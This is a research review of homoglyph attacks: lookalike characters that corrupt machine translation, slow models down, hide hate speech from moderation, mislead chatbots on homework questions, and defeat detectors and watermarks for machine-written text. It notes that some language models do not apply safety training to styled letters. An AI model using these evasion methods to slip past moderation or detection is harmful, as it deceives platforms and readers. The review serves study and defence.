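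*Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations* (2021) tested translation models on text in which characters were replaced with visually similar ones at a set rate, without searching for the most harmful swaps. Models that split text with byte-pair encoding failed. A character-level model did no better, scoring only 0.2 BLEU at a 50% replacement rate.

Processing text character by character does not solve the problem, although a model that never groups letters into larger tokens might be expected to lose only the swapped letter and read the rest. The study attributes the failure to the unknown code points and to the unfamiliar surroundings in which the remaining letters then appear. A model that translated from images of the text lost almost no translation quality, even when every character with a lookalike had been replaced.

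These replacement rates produce many more swaps than a budget of five allows. One study therefore covers text with a few well-chosen swaps, while the other covers text full of them, which is closer to the tweets that Cooper and colleagues collected.

### Google's and Microsoft's services

Boucher and colleagues also attacked two commercial services, Google Translate and Microsoft's Azure translator. Because each request cost money, they used only 20 sentences per service and limited the search to three rounds instead of ten, or about 130 requests per sentence at each budget. The attacks worked on both services, but 20 sentences are too few to estimate the loss in translation quality or rank the services.

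The sentences were also short, at fewer than 50 characters, although Azure accepted up to 10,000 at a time. Five swaps in such a sentence alter at least one character in ten and could affect most of the important words. The same five swaps in a page-long document would leave nearly all the sentences unchanged.

The researchers then gave each service the sentences they had optimised against the other, and these "appeared to be meaningfully effective" there too. So an attacker might prepare a text on one service and use it against another without sending the second any suspicious series of requests.

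It isn't clear why texts altered to disrupt one service also disrupted the other. The two services may have had similar vocabularies and so the same weak points, or the choice of swap may matter so little that almost any altered text would harm both. Boucher says in his thesis that random changes also tend to be quite effective, and that when he made examples by hand, the first or second attempt usually did what he wanted, especially against classifiers. Testing random swaps on the second service would have helped to separate the two explanations by showing whether they did as much damage as the swaps found by searching on the first.

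### Slowing a translation model down

Altered text can also slow a model down, and researchers call an input chosen for this purpose a sponge example. Boucher and colleagues ran the search again on Facebook's model with 500 sentences and the same budgets, this time keeping the versions that took longest to translate. They report that these at least doubled the model's running time. Reordering controls had by far the largest effect.

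The researchers don't say why homoglyphs had less effect, but a likely reason is how they counted changes. A homoglyph doesn't change the length of the text, whereas a reordering adds ten control characters, so five reorderings would double the length of a 50-character sentence.

Homoglyphs can still slow the model down in two ways. They break words into more tokens, so the model has more input to process. For example, "pеace" with a Cyrillic "е" is four tokens instead of one. Homoglyphs may also make the translation longer, which could matter more because the model does another round of computation for each token it generates. A loop like the one that repeats "and" dozens of times takes many rounds.

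In an earlier experiment, Ilia Shumailov, one of the researchers, and others slowed translation more by putting Chinese characters into Russian text, but a reader would notice those at once. Boucher and colleagues regard the hidden version as more useful to an attacker. They suggest that sending many such texts at the same time could make a translation service unavailable, though they didn't test this on a live service. Hiding the changes also has limited value here, because someone who sends requests directly to a service has no human reader to deceive and could send longer texts instead. Lookalikes would help mainly if ordinary users passed on the altered text without realising it.

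### Homoglyphs and spelling mistakes

Before anyone tested homoglyphs, researchers knew that small changes to letters could ruin a translation. Belinkov and Bisk reported in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017) that both artificial errors and people's real misspellings could ruin the output of the neural systems of the time. Some of those systems read text character by character, so the weakness wasn't limited to models with fixed lists of words.

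*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) tested whether adding artificial errors to a model's training data would help it translate text with natural misspellings, which it hadn't seen in training. The model became significantly more robust when the test text contained many mistakes, so a developer didn't need to collect every misspelling that people might make.

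Training on jumbled or missing letters is less certain to help against homoglyphs. A misspelling like "freind" uses letters that are common in the training data, and a model can learn to handle the changed order. "Friеnd" with a Cyrillic "е" has the right order but contains a character that may be absent from an English–French model's training data. Training on misspellings doesn't give that character a useful vector. The developer would probably have to add lookalikes to the training data too, and rare ones left out could still cause problems.

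Homoglyphs are also harder for users to correct than typing errors. Someone who gets a strange translation can look for a typing error and fix it, but a user whose sentence contains a homoglyph sees nothing to fix. That user may conclude that the service is bad or, worse, that the translation is right. Retyping the word on an ordinary keyboard would fix the problem, but few people would think of doing so.

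### Translating a post before moderating it

A platform that receives posts in many languages may translate them into one language and run a single hate-speech detector on the translations. It may also show the translations to moderators who can't read the original. In either case, a homoglyph in the original post can corrupt the translation before it reaches the detector or the moderators.

Boucher and colleagues describe how a government might exploit this to incite violence against a minority, using a language that no moderator at a large social media company speaks. If the government hides changes in its posts, the translation system produces harmless or meaningless sentences, which conceal the posts' meaning from both the detector and the moderators. The intended readers still see ordinary text.

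Translation and detection losses would combine. In a hypothetical example, a detector catches 80 of 100 hateful posts when the translations are accurate. If homoglyphs remove the hateful content from half of the translations, the same detector would catch only about 40 posts, or 80% of the 50 whose translations are still hateful. Translation errors could also turn a harmless word into an insult.

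If a platform translates posts before screening them for hate speech, where it looks for homoglyphs would matter a great deal. If the model mistranslates the altered word, the output may consist entirely of ordinary letters. A check on the translation would then miss the swap, but a check on the original post could still find it. If the model copies the word instead, the homoglyph may reach the hate-speech detector and cause an error there too.

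Automatic language detection could add another error before translation begins. A platform that mislabelled English posts as Czech, as Twitter did, might try to translate them from Czech, with unpredictable results.

Boucher and colleagues argue that this compound failure could happen, but they don't report a case of it. They tested translation and toxicity detection separately and never passed the output of one to the other. Their translation tests also went from English into French, while the scenario requires translation from a language the moderators don't know, probably into English. Languages differ in which letters have good lookalikes and in how much training data translation models have for them, so the English–French results can't show how large the effect would be.

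### Translation by large language models

The systems in these tests were built only for translation and date from 2021 or earlier. Many people now use large language models to translate, and there is reason to expect different results from them. Many of these models have byte-level tokenisers, which don't need unknown tokens, and were trained on text in many scripts. They might recognise a disguised word, or comment on the odd letter instead of translating the word. But no test from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of homoglyphs on translation by these models.

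Recent studies address related problems but don't measure how homoglyphs affect machine translation. *Automatically Generating Chinese Homophone Words to Probe Machine Translation Estimation Systems* (2025) examines programs that predict the quality of a translation without a reference, including some based on the language models Mixtral, DeepSeek and Yi. It took 167 Chinese texts containing any of five slang words and replaced those words with others that sound the same, leaving the translations unchanged. A robust program should give about the same scores before and after the replacement. But homophones may look quite different from each other, and the study tested programs that judge translations rather than produce them.

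*reWordBench* (2025) uses homoglyphs, along with many other alterations, to test reward models, which score the answers of other language models during training. It also uses translation, but only to paraphrase English sentences by machine-translating them into Spanish and back five times. It does not test how models translate sentences that contain homoglyphs. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* tests large language models directly, but on coursework questions rather than translation.

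A suitable experiment would simply give a current model the same sentences with and without homoglyphs and compare the translations. It should include both random swaps and ones found by a search, since the difference between their effects is unknown even for the older systems. It should also cover translation into a language that uses the substituted letters, as in the "paypal" case. A model that translates into Russian uses the Cyrillic "а" all the time and might treat it as part of a Russian word, whereas the letter may be meaningless to a model that translates into French.

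## Can large language models read text written with homoglyphs?

Reading a word such as "bаnk", with a Cyrillic "а", can involve three abilities. A model recognises the lookalike if it can tell that the second letter is Cyrillic, or at least that it looks like a Latin "a". It recovers the word if it treats "bаnk" as "bank". It succeeds at the task if it then gives the right answer, such as a correct translation of a sentence about a bank.

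A model can identify homoglyphs, recover the disguised words or interpret the text correctly without being able to do all three. It may recover a word from context without detecting the substituted letter, much as people read past typing errors. It may identify a single homoglyph but fail to understand a sentence full of them. It may also recover every word and still misjudge the text, an error it might have made even without the homoglyphs.

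### Styled letters and the models of 2024

In *Impact of Non-Standard Unicode Characters on Security and Comprehension*, Daniel and Pal (2024) tested 15 language models on 38 character sets, mostly with the question "Can you understand me?" Eighteen of the sets come from Unicode's mathematical alphabets. The others include full-width, circled and superscript letters, upside-down text, Japanese syllabic characters and Braille. None of the sets consists of Cyrillic letters that look nearly identical to Latin ones, so the results mainly concern styled letters.

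The researchers classified each answer as a comprehension error if the model failed to understand the input, a hallucination if it produced incorrect or misleading information, or a jailbreak if it followed instructions contrary to its intended use. There was no category for ordinary correct answers, and each model's three counts add up to 38. GPT-4o made no comprehension errors but hallucinated on eight of the 38 sets, so it may not have understood them all.

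| Model | Comprehension errors | Hallucinations | Both together (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 31 | 6 | 37 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 21 | 16 | 37 |
| Gemma 7B | 20 | 17 | 37 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 35 | 37 |
| Cohere R+ | 17 | 17 | 34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6 | 28 | 34 |
| Llama-3 70B | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 9 | 1 | 10 |
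| Claude 3 Haiku | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The last column is probably the best guide to how well a model could read, because the two kinds of error are hard to tell apart. Mixtral took the question in bold Gothic letters for a request to list countries beginning with "O", and listed four countries, of which only Oman does. That answer is a hallucination, but the model had clearly misunderstood the question too. The counts are also rough, since hallucinations total 184 in the breakdown by model and 203 in the breakdown by character set, although both cover the same 570 answers.

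Models that could read the styled text did not always apply their safety training to it.

Some misreadings reflect where the characters normally occur. When a question was written in double-struck letters, such as "ℂ", Llama-2 answered as if the question were about linear algebra, and Phi-3 as if it were about complex numbers. Gemma responded to full-width letters with a mixture of English and Japanese. These errors resemble those of the image generators, which drew Greek buildings when a prompt contained a Greek letter. GPT-3.5, however, answered most of the sets with Python code, and Daniel and Pal couldn't explain why.

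Other answers show that a model can have one of the three abilities without another. GPT-4 identified a bold Greek alpha on its own but couldn't interpret a greeting written in the same alphabet. Gemma claimed to understand two of the sets but gave irrelevant replies when the researchers used them to ask for a story about a duck. Llama-3 answered prompts in typewriter-style letters coherently but misread "duck" as "dragon". Asking a model "Can you understand me?" is therefore a weak test, because it can answer "yes" without being able to do anything else with the text.

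Newer models have replaced all 15, so the counts are now mainly of historical interest.

### Homework questions with disguised digits

*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, published in May 2026, describes an attempt to discourage students from pasting their homework into chatbots. The researchers looked for changes to the questions that a person would hardly notice but that would lead a model to a wrong answer. They collected 164 questions from a course on discrete mathematics, which covers topics such as logic, proofs and counting. After removing those with pictures, they tested the remaining 69 on ChatGPT and Gemini. They tried only a few on Claude, because it requires an account and they worried that saved prompts might weaken the method.

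Homoglyphs alone did not reliably stop the models from answering a familiar question, even when nearly every character had been altered and people found the text hard to read. The researchers suggest that the models had memorised such questions from textbooks and websites. To test this, they deleted a word from a standard exercise, which asks whether the product of a nonzero rational number and an irrational number is always irrational. Without the word "rational", the answer is no, because √2 is nonzero and √2 × √2 = 2. The models put the missing word back and proved the textbook version.

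The researchers therefore changed or added a number in many of the questions and replaced it with a lookalike that the models couldn't identify when asked directly. The table shows four examples.

| What a person sees | What the model worked on |
|---|---|
| The product of 7x and y | The product of x and y |
| A 6-gallon jug of water | The 8-gallon jug in the textbook |
| 7/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … + 1/2ⁿ | 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … + 1/2ⁿ |
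| A grammar for n zeros followed by 7n ones | A grammar for n zeros followed by n ones |

In each case the model replaced the digit it couldn't read with something more familiar, or left it out. The sum in the third example is 4 − 1/2ⁿ, but the standard series sums to 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so a student who copied that result would be wrong. In the first example, the model's proof was about a slightly different product, but the conclusion that the product is irrational still holds, because 7x is rational whenever x is. A marker might not deduct much for the difference.

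ChatGPT responded that a couple of the symbols in the series seemed not to have displayed correctly. It then treated the question as the standard one and recovered the wrong number for the unusual character.

Altering more digits could make the disguise less effective. When the researchers replaced every numerator in the series with lookalikes of "7", ChatGPT read them all as π. It then factored out π and did the rest of the algebra normally. Its method would give π(1 − 1/2ⁿ) instead of 7(1 − 1/2ⁿ), which a student could correct by changing one symbol.

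The study doesn't give the models' accuracy before and after the changes. It reports how much work it took to get a wrong answer:

| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per question | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| Most attempts for one question | 5 | 12 |
| Average characters altered | 3.09 | 3.01 |
| Fewest and most characters altered | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 |

Since the minimum is zero, each model probably got at least one question wrong without any homoglyph. The researchers also don't compare the disguised questions with the same modified questions written in ordinary digits. A model that has memorized the 8-gallon version might start with 8 gallons even if it could read the "6", so part of the effect may come from the new wording.

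The researchers report that they could defeat the models on every question. That is largely because they picked lookalikes that the models had already failed to recognise, and could try again if an attempt didn't work. They mention that models could identify other homoglyphs and convert them back. The study is good evidence that current chatbots fail to recognise some homoglyphs and can give confident wrong answers as a result, but it can't be used to estimate how often an arbitrary homoglyph would mislead them.

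### Contracts and Cyrillic spelling

Tests with ordinary Cyrillic lookalikes give a very different impression. In the blog post *The new DDoS*, the independent developer paultendo asked whether someone could hide an unfavourable term from an AI contract reviewer by swapping letters in a word such as "liability". The developer tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-instant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with eight types of attack on three types of document.

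The developer paultendo reports that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 interpreted every substitution correctly in every run, even with 57% of the characters replaced. Most attacks on older classifiers replaced a far smaller share. The developer also warns that homoglyphs still cause problems for the software around a model, including safety filters, search and screen readers, and can raise the cost of using a model up to fivefold.

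One developer did this work in a day, using a little over 130 requests. The developer set the models' temperature to 0, which makes them choose the most probable next token and so give nearly the same answer each time, so repeated runs add little independent evidence. The documents may also have been easy to repair, because contracts use many stock phrases. In "The seller аssumes аll liаbility for dаmаges", every word is easy to infer from the surrounding letters.

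*CyrillicQA* (2026) replaced the whole alphabet, using a program to convert 790 English questions into phonetic symbols and then into Cyrillic letters. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and each had two possible answers. GPT-5.2 chose the correct answer for 655 questions, or 82.91%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The Cyrillic letters in that test stood for English sounds, so a table of lookalikes would not have helped GPT-5.2 read them. The model must have recovered much of the meaning another way, probably from what it had learned about how Cyrillic letters sound. Some of its errors may have been ordinary mistakes rather than misreadings, since the questions are designed to elicit popular falsehoods. The result shows that GPT-5.2 could understand English in a script hardly ever used for it, but not how well the model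 identifies homoglyphs.

### Disguised Chinese posts

Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how models moderate disguised text. Their benchmark, SinoGlyphBench, contains Chinese posts in four categories: attacks on a social group, other abuse, harmless text, and text too unclear to judge. The researchers marked the words in each post that determined its correct category, such as an insult or the name of its target. They then altered only those words, only the rest of the text, or both.

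Each comparison paired an altered text with its original, using the same model and instructions. The table shows the average results across 176,916 such pairs.

| Part of the text altered | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Correct decisions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Only the decisive words | 4.4 | 77.3% |
| Only the other words | 2.1 | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 | 68.3% |

When both the decisive words and the other words were altered, the share of harmful posts that the models missed rose by 12.5 percentage points. The gap between altering the decisive words and altering the others barely changed when the researchers controlled for the number of altered characters. The models also changed many decisions when only the other words were altered. A model that recognizes an insult may still need the rest of the sentence to tell whether the writer is using it or quoting someone else.

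#### Where the models went wrong

The researchers asked each model to copy the text exactly as it appeared, write out the intended message, explain it briefly and choose a category. They could then look for the first step where an answer went wrong.

| Earliest error | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Copying the visible text | 24.8% |
| Recovering the intended message | 12.0% |
| Choosing the category | 32.8% |
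| No error | 30.4% |

(An additional 0.1% of answers were unusable.)

GPT-5.5 misjudged two posts because it failed to recover the original text. In one, it turned a slang word for transgender women into "women raised by women" and judged the derogatory post harmless. In the other, it left a disguised reference to feminists mostly unchanged and treated an attack on them as neutral discussion.

The models also had trouble categorizing the original posts, so their 32.8% accuracy in choosing the category of disguised posts doesn't measure the effect of the disguise. Their accuracy on the originals was about 50%, judging by the published results for each category. They correctly classified 89.4% of the harmless originals but only 29.6% of those with general abuse. They would probably have made many of the same errors without any altered characters.

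The models classified about 45% of the altered posts correctly, but only 30.4% of answers had no error at any step. The models must therefore have chosen the right category for about 15% of the posts despite an error in copying or recovering the text. Some may have guessed well or understood enough of the message. Others may have corrected the characters while copying them, which the benchmark counts as an error even though it helps with moderation.

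How these errors are classified also depends on how much the researchers allowed the model's text to differ from the correct version. The share classified as copying errors ranged from 16.7% to 33.8% under looser or stricter limits.

#### Chinese components and foreign lookalikes

Splitting a Chinese character into its parts differs from replacing Latin "a" with Cyrillic "а". When 加 becomes 力口, one character turns into two, and a reader can see the change. Both parts are ordinary Chinese characters, so the disguise doesn't need a foreign letter. None of Unicode's four normalisation forms would rejoin them, and a program that tried to would have to avoid joining two separate words that happened to be adjacent.

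Replacing those parts with the Japanese カロ is closer to a homoglyph swap, because it keeps almost the same shapes but changes their code points. The two annotators read these versions at least as easily as the split ones, recovering every character disguised with foreign lookalikes and 99.08% of those that were only split. In a separate comparison of 200 pairs, they usually preferred the version with foreign lookalikes.

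The foreign lookalikes were harder for models. The table shows the share of each model's originally correct decisions that stayed correct, for a balanced set of 157 posts. Both the decisive words and the others were altered, and the models were given no warning about disguises.

| Model | Characters split into parts | Foreign lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.2% | 85.4% |
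| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.2% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.6% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.5% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% |
| Intern-S2 Preview | 82.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.2% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 68.1% | 68.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.6% | 60.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 62.8% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9% | 43.3% |

Each percentage is based on about 100 decisions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and most of the other models is too large for that. A model that kept its decisions wasn't necessarily accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview classified 67.2% of the original posts correctly, compared with 71.0% for GPT-5.5.

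Foreign lookalikes caused the models more trouble than split characters when the posts were given as text, but not when they were given as images. With text, the 12 models kept an average of 76.2% of their correct decisions with foreign lookalikes and 83.6% with split characters. With images, the averages for the ten models that accept them were 80.7% and 78.1%. This suggests that the changed code points, rather than the shapes, made the lookalikes harder to read.

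Warning the models that the text might be disguised raised the text averages slightly, to 77.6% for foreign lookalikes and 84.6% for split characters, but the effect varied by model. With foreign lookalikes throughout the post, GPT-5.5 improved from 66.7% to 76.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62.8% to 58.1%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also interpreted every substitution correctly in the contract test. The two results are compatible because the contract test used predictable English with nearly identical Cyrillic letters, while the other used Chinese slang and insults whose meaning often depended on a single character. Wang and colleagues also asked for a difficult judgment about the text, which a model can get wrong even after reading every word.

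### Why larger models may cope better

A homoglyph often breaks a familiar word into several tokens, and large models seem to handle this much better than small ones. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this splitting by giving models school maths problems with every character as a separate token but no letters changed. In the table, the number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

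| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens | Accuracy with one token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 69.6% |

The largest Qwen3 model lost less than three percentage points of accuracy, while the smallest lost more than half of its accuracy. A large model must be able to assemble words from single letters, even though it normally receives them as larger pieces. This probably explains part of the difference between the small classifiers of earlier experiments and current chatbots. But this test used only correct letters, and with homoglyphs the model also has to identify the letter that each one replaces.

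Zhuo and colleagues also inserted an invisible character after every visible one. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%. The 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, answering without a separate reasoning stage, fell from 94.1% to 43.4%. It often wrote out a clean version of the problem before solving it, and its success depended heavily on whether that version was right:

| What Qwen3 did | Share of answers | Correct solutions |
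|---|---|---|
| Wrote out the problem correctly | 22.4% | 93% |
| Wrote it out with errors or omissions | 44.9% | 28% |
| Did not write it out | 32.7% | 33% |

Telling the model to remove the extra characters before solving a problem raised its overall accuracy to 66.0%, and showing it a worked example raised accuracy to 78.8%. The gains from the instruction suggest that recovering the text helped the model solve the problems, and not just that easy problems were also easier to write out.

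The model recovered the text by producing whole words or large parts of words at once, rather than by copying every second character. This suggests that it had already inferred what the words were. The researchers found that some of its attention heads, the components that determine which tokens influence each other, focused mainly on the visible characters. They hypothesize that the model gradually filters out the noise as the text passes through its layers.

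Context can reveal a word whose letters are unclear, provided the context is readable. When Zhuo and colleagues put background information before each problem and disguised both, the same Qwen3 model's accuracy fell from 43.4% to as little as 5.2%, depending on the length of the added text. Background information in ordinary text made almost no difference.

Varied training data probably also matters. Daniel and Pal blame many of the failures in their test on characters that are rare in training text. None of their 15 models handled circled Japanese characters or eight-dot Braille, which people seldom use to write sentences. Cyrillic "а" is much less likely to cause this problem because it is so common in Russian text.

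Larger models did not always do better. Claude 3 Haiku, one of the smaller models in Daniel and Pal's test, misread far fewer character sets than Llama-3 70B. On Chinese posts, Intern-S1-Pro, with a trillion parameters, kept fewer of its correct decisions once the posts were disguised than Intern-S2 Preview, a later model with 35 billion. Differences in training data or methods may have mattered more than size.

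### Numbers, names and code

Inferring a word from context works because most words are partly predictable, but digits often are not. If one letter of "liability" is unreadable, the other eight determine the word, but if the first digit of "30 days" is unreadable, the phrase could mean any of several periods. A model that fills the gap with the most common number may produce a contract summary that sounds normal but gives the wrong deadline. The models did something similar with the jugs and the series, where they fell back on the textbook version.

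Names cause a different problem, because correcting the letters can be a mistake. "Pаypal.com" with a Cyrillic "а" is a different web address from PayPal's own. A chatbot asked whether the link is safe needs to recognise the Cyrillic letter. If it treats the address as "paypal.com", it makes the mistake the fraudster wants people to make, and its answer will help the fraud. The same correction would be harmless if the user only wanted a summary of a message about PayPal.

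In program code, a name must match character for character. Python accepts Cyrillic letters in names and treats "scope" and "ѕсоре" as separate variables, although they look the same on screen. A model that reads both as "scope" might explain what the author seems to have intended and miss why the program behaves differently. A model that rewrites the code could also change its behaviour by "correcting" only one of the names.

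The contract test and SinoGlyphBench mainly measure whether a model arrives at the intended meaning, so a high score on either is weak evidence that the model can check a web address or a piece of code for homoglyphs. A useful test for these cases would also score whether the model reports the foreign character.

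## Can homoglyphs hide who or what wrote a text?

Teachers and publishers use detection software to judge whether a language model wrote a text, and forensic linguists compare writing styles to judge which person wrote it. Homoglyphs can interfere with both judgements because each depends on patterns in words and letters.

### How detectors recognise machine-written text

One kind of detector is a classifier. Developers train a model such as RoBERTa on many texts labelled "human" or "machine", and it learns what is typical of each. A homoglyph breaks a familiar word into tokens that were rare in the training texts.

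The other kind uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. Language models tend to choose likely words, so very predictable text is a sign of machine writing. The usual measure is perplexity:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ))

N is the number of tokens, and p(tᵢ) is the probability the language model gives each token based on the tokens before it. If a sentence has five tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, its perplexity is 2. If a swap breaks one token into four fragments, each with a probability of 0.01, the perplexity rises to about 14, and the sentence looks much less like machine writing.

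*NormDetect* (2026) measured this shift for Binoculars, a detector that divides a text's perplexity by a related measure from a second model and classifies text with a low ratio as machine-written. Texts with homoglyphs averaged 489 tokens, compared with 327 after cleaning. Their average ratio was 0.93, compared with 0.80 for unaltered texts, which is close to the cut-off. Recall fell from 75.5% to 4.2%, although each figure probably comes from only about 50 texts.

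### The first result, on GPT-2

*Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (Wolff and Wolff, 2020) reports what appears to be the earliest test. It used 5,000 texts by GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and a RoBERTa classifier trained to recognise GPT-2's writing. The classifier detected 97.44% of the original texts, but only 0.26% (13 texts) after Cyrillic lookalikes replaced every "a" and "e".

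Replacing only 1.5% of the characters still reduced recall to between 14% and 42%, depending on which letters the researchers chose. An accented "é" lowered recall almost as much as a Cyrillic "е", even though readers can see the accent. Ordinary misspellings in 5% of the words reduced recall to 22.68%.

To find out why, Wolff and Wolff had a small version of GPT-2 predict each word in 50 texts of each kind, and recorded how far down its list of guesses the actual word came. The average position was 14 for machine-written texts, 128 for human ones and 371 for machine-written texts with homoglyphs. The altered texts were even less predictable than human writing, so they resembled neither kind, but the classifier labelled nearly all of them human. Wolff and Wolff conclude that it had learned what is typical of machine writing and labelled everything else human.

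The researchers also tested 20 texts on GROVER, a detector of machine-written news. It classified 19 of them as machine-written with high confidence, but only four after the homoglyph swaps. The researchers didn't alter any human texts, so their results show that swaps can hide machine writing but not whether they can cause human writing to be classified as machine-written.

### Seven detectors in *SilverSpeak*

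Creo and Pudasaini (2024), in *SilverSpeak*, tested seven detectors on five datasets, each with 1,000 human-written and 1,000 machine-written texts. In both kinds of text, they replaced either 5% to 20% of the characters, chosen at random, or every character that had a lookalike.

They scored the detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which counts true and false positives (TP and FP) and true and false negatives (TN and FN):

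MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect detector has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and guessing gives about 0. MCC is a better choice than F1 here because a detector that labels every text as machine-written gets an F1 of 0.67 on these datasets, but its MCC counts as 0.

Replacing 5% of the characters lowered the average Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over all the detectors and datasets from 0.64 to 0.17, and making every possible replacement lowered it to −0.01. The table averages the published scores for six detectors over four datasets.

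| Detector | Unaltered | 5% replaced | All possible replaced | Label for nearly all heavily altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguGPT | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Human |
| Binoculars | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.06 | Human |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.87 | 0.26 | −0.10 | Human |
| OpenAI's detector | 0.12 | −0.01 | −0.01 | Human |
| DetectGPT | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Machine |
| Ghostbuster | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.01 | Machine |

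Ghostbuster held up best against light alteration. OpenAI's detector and DetectGPT performed poorly even on unaltered text, so they had little accuracy to lose. Creo and Pudasaini found that adjusting the cut-off for each dataset could improve both detectors, but they kept the original settings.

An MCC near zero can result from opposite failures. Binoculars caught 94% of unaltered machine-written scientific abstracts, but only 24% with 5% of the characters replaced and 3% with 10% replaced, a failure that would benefit a cheat. (The paper lists these figures as precision, but its accuracy figures show that the precision and recall columns are swapped.) Ghostbuster ended up labelling nearly every text as machine-written, including those by people, which could harm honest writers.

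To see what happened inside ArguGPT, a RoBERTa classifier, the researchers plotted the vectors it produced for each text. The unaltered human-written and machine-written texts formed two separate groups. The altered texts formed a third group that mixed both kinds, so the last stage of the classifier had little basis for telling them apart.

The seventh detector looks for a watermark, a statistical pattern that a language model can leave in its own output. Before each token, the model uses the previous one to select a "green" share of its vocabulary and then favours green tokens. A detector that knows the rule counts them:

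z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of green tokens, T the total number and γ the share expected by chance. If γ is 0.25, a 200-token text with 110 green tokens has a z of 9.8, which is overwhelming evidence of a watermark. Homoglyphs change many of the tokens and therefore the green lists for the tokens that follow. If the altered text had 300 tokens, 90 of them green, z would be only 2. In the experiment, the watermark detector's MCC fell to 0.18 when 5% of the characters were replaced and to about zero when more were.

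### The RAID benchmark

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is a shared test built from more than six million texts by 11 language models. The researchers applied 11 kinds of alteration and tested 12 detectors, including four commercial ones. To make the detectors easier to compare, they set each one's cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered human texts. The table gives the share of machine-written texts that each of six detectors caught.

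| Detector | Unaltered | With homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero (commercial) | 66.5% | 66.2% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 59.3% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 37.7% |
| GLTR | 62.6% | 24.3% |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 | 56.7% | 21.3% |
| Originality (commercial) | 85.0% | 9.3% |

The detector that performed best on unaltered text performed worst on text with homoglyphs. GPTZero's performance hardly dropped, and RADAR's dropped relatively little. Dugan and colleagues attribute RADAR's resistance to adversarial training, in which a model learns from texts altered to fool it.

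But RADAR may have held up less well than the table suggests. *Attacking Only Half the Data* tested it on a sample of the same benchmark, with a stricter cut-off that flagged only 1% of unaltered human texts. RADAR caught 24% of the unaltered machine-written texts and none of the altered ones. When both the human and the machine-written texts contained homoglyphs, its AUC was 0.57, little better than guessing. It seems to have given most altered texts a fairly high score whether a human or a machine wrote them, which would look like robustness at the looser cut-off.

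The result for Originality may be out of date. According to Penn Engineering's *Detecting Machine Generated Text*, soon after the researchers released RAID, the company contacted them and began using it to find weaknesses in its product.

### Why one detector stopped getting worse

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, from October 2026, reports a less complete failure. Before any swaps, its RoBERTa classifier, trained on the M4 collection, caught all the machine-written texts in the test. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that a five-letter word contains at least one swap.

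| Characters replaced | Texts that evaded detection | Average machine score | Chance that a word is altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 0.868 | 23% |
| 10% | 32% | 0.682 | 41% |
| 15% | 40% | 0.600 | 56% |
| 20% | 41% | 0.590 | 67% |
| 30% | 41% | 0.584 | 83% |

The study doesn't explain why evasion stops at 41%. The average number of swaps per text kept rising, so the program hadn't run out of letters to replace. Unaltered words don't seem to explain why the remaining texts were detected either, since many more words were altered at 30% than at 20%.

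At every level, the average score almost equals the share of texts that the classifier still caught, as one would expect if it gave nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1. So the swaps probably reversed its verdict completely on about two fifths of the texts and hardly affected it on the rest. Those may have had some other feature that the classifier associated with machines, such as their punctuation or length.

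The classifier may also tend to answer "machine". At its normal cut-off, it flagged 76.3% of unaltered human-written scientific abstracts. Wolff and Wolff's classifier had the opposite tendency with unfamiliar text, which would explain much of the difference between 41% and near-total evasion. Two other differences may have contributed. Wolff and Wolff concentrated on the letters that did the most damage, and the newer test used short texts, averaging about 300 characters, so the same percentage meant fewer swaps than in a long text.

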